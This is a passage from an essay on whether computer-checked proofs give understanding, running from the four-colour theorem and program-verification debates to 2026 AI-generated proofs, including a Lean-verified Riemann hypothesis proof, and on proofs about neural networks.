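In 2005, Georges Gonthier resolved most of the worry about trust by completing a proof in Coq, a program that checks every logical step. He used a later version of the argument, with 633 arrangements. Anyone who doubts the theorem now has to doubt Coq's small core, which many other proofs also rely on. Gonthier found some elegant mathematics about flat maps while working on the proof, but it still goes through the 633 arrangements one by one. According to Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a Japanese report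 on interviews with mathematicians, Terence Tao says nobody has yet found a conceptually clear proof.

Maps on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, show what such a proof might look like. Every map on a torus has a country with at most six neighbours. With seven colours, one can therefore shrink that country away, colour the rest, and put it back in a colour none of its neighbours has. Some maps on a torus do need seven. The same argument gives six colours for a flat map, which always has a country with at most five neighbours, and it is easy to see how the number depends on the surface. But nobody can see from the 633 arrangements why the answer for flat maps is four and not five.

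### A proof of 200 terabytes

A computer proof can consist entirely of steps that anyone could follow. Suppose we want to colour the numbers from 1 to 5 red or blue so that no sum a + b = c is all one colour. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. But 5 can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue because 2 + 3 = 5, so the colouring is impossible.

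In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved a much larger problem of this kind. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. They proved that one can colour the numbers up to 7,824 with two colours so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825. The team divided the problem into about a million cases, which 800 processors solved in about two days, and the resulting proof fills about 200 terabytes.

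A reader could check any small part of that proof, and a program can check all of it. But reading more of it wouldn't help anyone see why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at 5,000 or 10,000. A neural network verifier that splits a problem into cases produces a similar kind of certificate.

### The dispute over program proofs

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that proofs about programs would never earn the confidence that people have in mathematics. In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. They explain it to colleagues, who look for mistakes, simplify the argument, generalise it and use it in their own work. A program verification is a very long list of shallow steps about one program. Nobody wants to read it, so this process never starts. They added that programs change all the time, and even a small change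 can require a new proof.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed an early version of their paper as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". A more useful reply is that people can scrutinise one small proof checker thoroughly and then rely on it for every proof it accepts. This answers the point about confidence, but De Millo and his co-authors also described people simplifying and generalising a result. Mathematicians usually come to understand a theorem by doing this work, which a checker does not do.

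In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the three had chosen the wrong objection. A community can accept an invalid proof, as mathematicians did with Kempe's, and nothing stops people from discussing a proof about a program. Fetzer objected instead that programs run on physical machines. People can prove that a program works on an idealised machine, but only experience can show that a real machine behaves like the ideal one. Ten computer scientists signed a letter calling his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accusing him of distorting the aims of verification. The logician Jon Barwise was calmer. He regarded such proofs as applied mathematics, which is always about a model, so engineers have to check separately how well the model fits.

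Fetzer was right that there is a gap between the idealised machine and the physical one, as rounding errors and Rowhammer show. But understanding a proof better doesn't close the gap, because the proof is still about the idealised machine.

### Explanation and understanding

Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of the thing it is about, so that one can change the thing and see how the result changes. One example is a proof that √2 is irrational, which depends on the prime factorisation of 2. Suppose √2 were a fraction a/b. Then a² = 2b². The left side has an even number of factors of 2, since squaring doubles the count, and the right side has an odd number. That is impossible, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. The argument still works if we replace 2 with 3 or 5 and count factors of that prime instead. It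 fails for 4, which contributes two factors of 2 and so leaves an even number on both sides, and √4 is a whole number.

Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected that some proofs people find explanatory don't fit this pattern, and that whether a proof explains depends on what someone wants to know. Gila Hanna, who studies mathematics education, made a similar distinction for classrooms, between proofs that show only that a theorem is true and proofs that also show why. Students who already have the formula n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n can prove it by induction, by checking that it holds for 1 and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. If they instead pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on, they see that every pair has the same total. They can then add up 3, 7, 11 and so on to 39 without a new formula, as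 five pairs of 42, which make 210.

Other philosophers focus on the person who understands. Alison Hills describes understanding why something is true as a set of abilities: following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons differ slightly. People can learn that a claim is true from an expert, but taking the expert's word for it doesn't give them these abilities. Neither does a certificate.

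Henk de Regt has a related criterion for scientific theories. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing an exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Intelligibility depends on the scientists' skills, so a theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another.

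Emily Sullivan thinks people can often understand the world better by using a machine-learning model they don't understand. She thinks the main limit is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about. Doctors already know a lot about how the look of a skin lesion relates to cancer, so a network that classifies lesions can add to their understanding even if they can't follow its computations. People learn much less from a network that guesses sexual orientation from photographs, because there is little evidence about what its successes mean. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart disagree with Sullivan, and argue that not understanding a network limits what people can understand with it.

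Sullivan's argument, even if correct, is about understanding skin cancer. People who verify the network want to know what it will do, including on an image unlike any that doctors have seen.

### Three tests

These accounts suggest three tests for someone who claims to understand why a system has a property:

- Can they answer new questions about the system, beyond those that follow from the property itself?
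- Can they predict what a change to the system would do?
- Can they repair a fault?

The first test needs its qualification because people can use a result without understanding it. For example, number theorists have proved many theorems by assuming an unproved hypothesis. Given a bare certificate for the hypothesis, they could drop the assumption from all those theorems without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

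The repair test is also too easy as it stands, because a person can repair a network without knowing why its output was wrong. Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur showed in 2021 how to compute a small change to one layer of a network that provably corrects its output on chosen inputs. Such a change can alter the network's outputs on other inputs, so a person who understands the fault should also be able to say what else the repair will affect. For example, after OpenJDK's maintainers repaired TimSort, other researchers reported another bug in it in 2018.

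### From a counterexample to an explanation

When verification fails, a counterexample proves that there is a fault but may not be enough to repair it. Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*, points out that a counterexample can contain millions of true-or-false values, most of them irrelevant. He describes a program that extracts the relevant ones and tries it on a small railway.

Signal 21 stands before a set of points that lead to track 1 when set to the right and track 2 when set to the left. The signal may be green only when the route is reserved and clear and the points are set correctly. Eriksson deliberately deletes the check that track 1 is clear. The verifier then finds a situation in which the signal is green, the points are set to the right, and a train is standing on track 1.

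The program works backwards from the broken rule through the definitions of terms such as "safe" and "occupied". At each step it looks for facts that would have changed the result if they had been different. Where several facts are available, it generally prefers those that come from real inputs, such as track sensors, to those about the layout. This produces three branches:

- the signal is green
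- the route over track 1 is unsafe, because a sensor reports a train there
- the route over track 2 is unsafe, because the points are set the other way.

Only the branch about track 1 leads to the fault, since the control logic never reads that sensor. The branch about the green signal is also correct, because engineers could satisfy the safety rule by keeping the signal red forever, but then no train would ever use the line. Eriksson says it isn't clear how an algorithm could pick the right branch, because that requires understanding what the system is for.

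This method also depends on engineers having defined "safe" and "occupied". A counterexample for a network is usually a set of pixel values, and nobody has comparable definitions for the network's hidden units. Researchers could therefore agree that a network had mistaken a sloth for a race car while still disagreeing about why adversarial examples exist.

Mitsch, in *Formal Artifacts as Explanations for System Correctness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, makes the opposing case that models and proofs can themselves explain why a system is safe. Invariants are the best evidence for this. Take a car that has to stop before an obstacle. At speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate b, it needs a distance of

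$$\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

If we ignore reaction time, the car is safe as long as its distance from the obstacle never falls below the distance it needs to stop. A proof shows that this condition, the invariant, holds at the start, that every action of the controller preserves it, and that it rules out a collision. Anyone who knows the invariant can predict the effect of a change. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and 80 metres if they are half as strong.

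Mitsch wants people to be able to inspect a proof in increasing detail, from its main invariants down to individual logical steps. The lowest level is mainly useful to a proof checker, and Mitsch concedes that its size makes it hard for people to decipher. A proof can also succeed for a bad reason, such as a model that leaves out important behaviour. If the model of the car covered only dry roads, the invariant would seem just as clear to a reader, but the car could still crash in the rain.

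So some proof artefacts do explain, but mostly when a person has put an invariant into them, and trained networks come without one.

### Proofs written by AI

In 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs much faster than mathematicians could read them. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing each, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

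Some of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a proof checker similar to Coq. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that the statement checked in Lean may not match the intended theorem. Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by saying that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. That statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A person has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, much as a person has to judge the specification of a network. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

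The Lean code can also prove the right theorem with a different argument from the paper's. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found this mismatch in OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but anyone who studies the paper to learn why the checked proof works is studying a different argument.

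On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean and has no prose version. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it. The communities had confirmed that it proves a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and had run it through several independent checkers. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

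People became confident in the proof within a day, before they understood it. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them might make no sense, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, which is very close to the social process that De Millo and his co-authors described.

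Tymoczko's objection has also returned. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say that a proof is special because a person can in principle check it without trusting anyone. Head Topics reports that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said before Alpöge's announcement that a vast Lean proof nobody could read would not, for him, be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

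These objections don't give anyone a reason to doubt the result. They concern what mathematicians want from a proof. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified the work of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London. Kim was glad to have the problem solved but didn't know whether anyone understood the solution. (That proof had not yet passed verification either, so he had to do without both kinds of assurance.)

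Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, distinguishes two reasons people might not understand a proof. It may be badly explained, which mathematicians can work on, or too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects researchers to make progress by splitting long proofs into parts and studying those. Alpöge expects someone to simplify his proof greatly, according to his note, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He may be right, but fifty years of work on the four-colour theorem haven't produced a conceptual proof.

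Alpöge can pass some of the tests. He knows that his proof adapts a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov for a simpler setting. He also knows roughly which step of that argument fails for whole numbers and had to be replaced. He said that the method extends easily to a more general hypothesis, and the checked code does prove a version of that hypothesis. He and Claude together could therefore answer a related question, though it is harder to say how much of this ability was his. Nobody could have answered that question from a certificate for the original hypothesis alone.

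### Three proofs about a network

The same tests give different results for three kinds of proof about a neural network.

Case-split proofs explain the least. Suppose a verifier has proved, by working through thousands of cases, that an aircraft's collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. If someone asks about an aircraft slightly to one side, or adjusts a few weights, the verifier generally has to run again. Shubham Ugare and colleagues showed in 2023 that a verifier can reuse its earlier splits to check a slightly altered network faster, but no person can use those splits to predict what the alteration will do.

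The compact proofs about the Max-of-4 networks do much better. A person who knows that attention grows by a factor of about 3.44 with each step in value can predict the effect of doubling the attention scores. Each step would then multiply attention by about 11.8, so in a list with one 40 and three 39s, the share going to the 40 would rise from 53 to about 80 percent. They could also propose doubling the scores to repair errors on near-ties. They couldn't make similar predictions or propose repairs for the copying step, because nobody knows how it works.

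With an unreadable explanation of the kind ARC hopes for, developers might be able to use an algorithm to predict reliably what a change to the network would do. They still wouldn't understand the network by de Regt's criterion, because they couldn't see any consequences for themselves.

The verdicts therefore depend on which sense of understanding one uses:

| Type of proof | A person can tell the story | Much shorter than the list of cases | An algorithm can answer new questions with it |
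|---|---|---|---|
| Case-split proof | Only for tiny networks | Sometimes | Very few |
| Compact proof | Mostly | Yes | Yes, about the same task |
| Unreadable explanation | No | Yes, if the plan works | Yes, if the plan works |

Unexplained dimensionality and surprise accounting both measure how much remains unexplained, so they apply mainly to the middle column. Neither measures what a person could do with the explanation.

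An AI system might translate an unreadable explanation into one that people can follow. Head Topics reports that Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, hopes AI will become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs. But people would need evidence that the readable explanation describes the same mechanism as the unreadable one. In the Navier–Stokes case, the paper and the checked proof didn't match even though they came from the same company.
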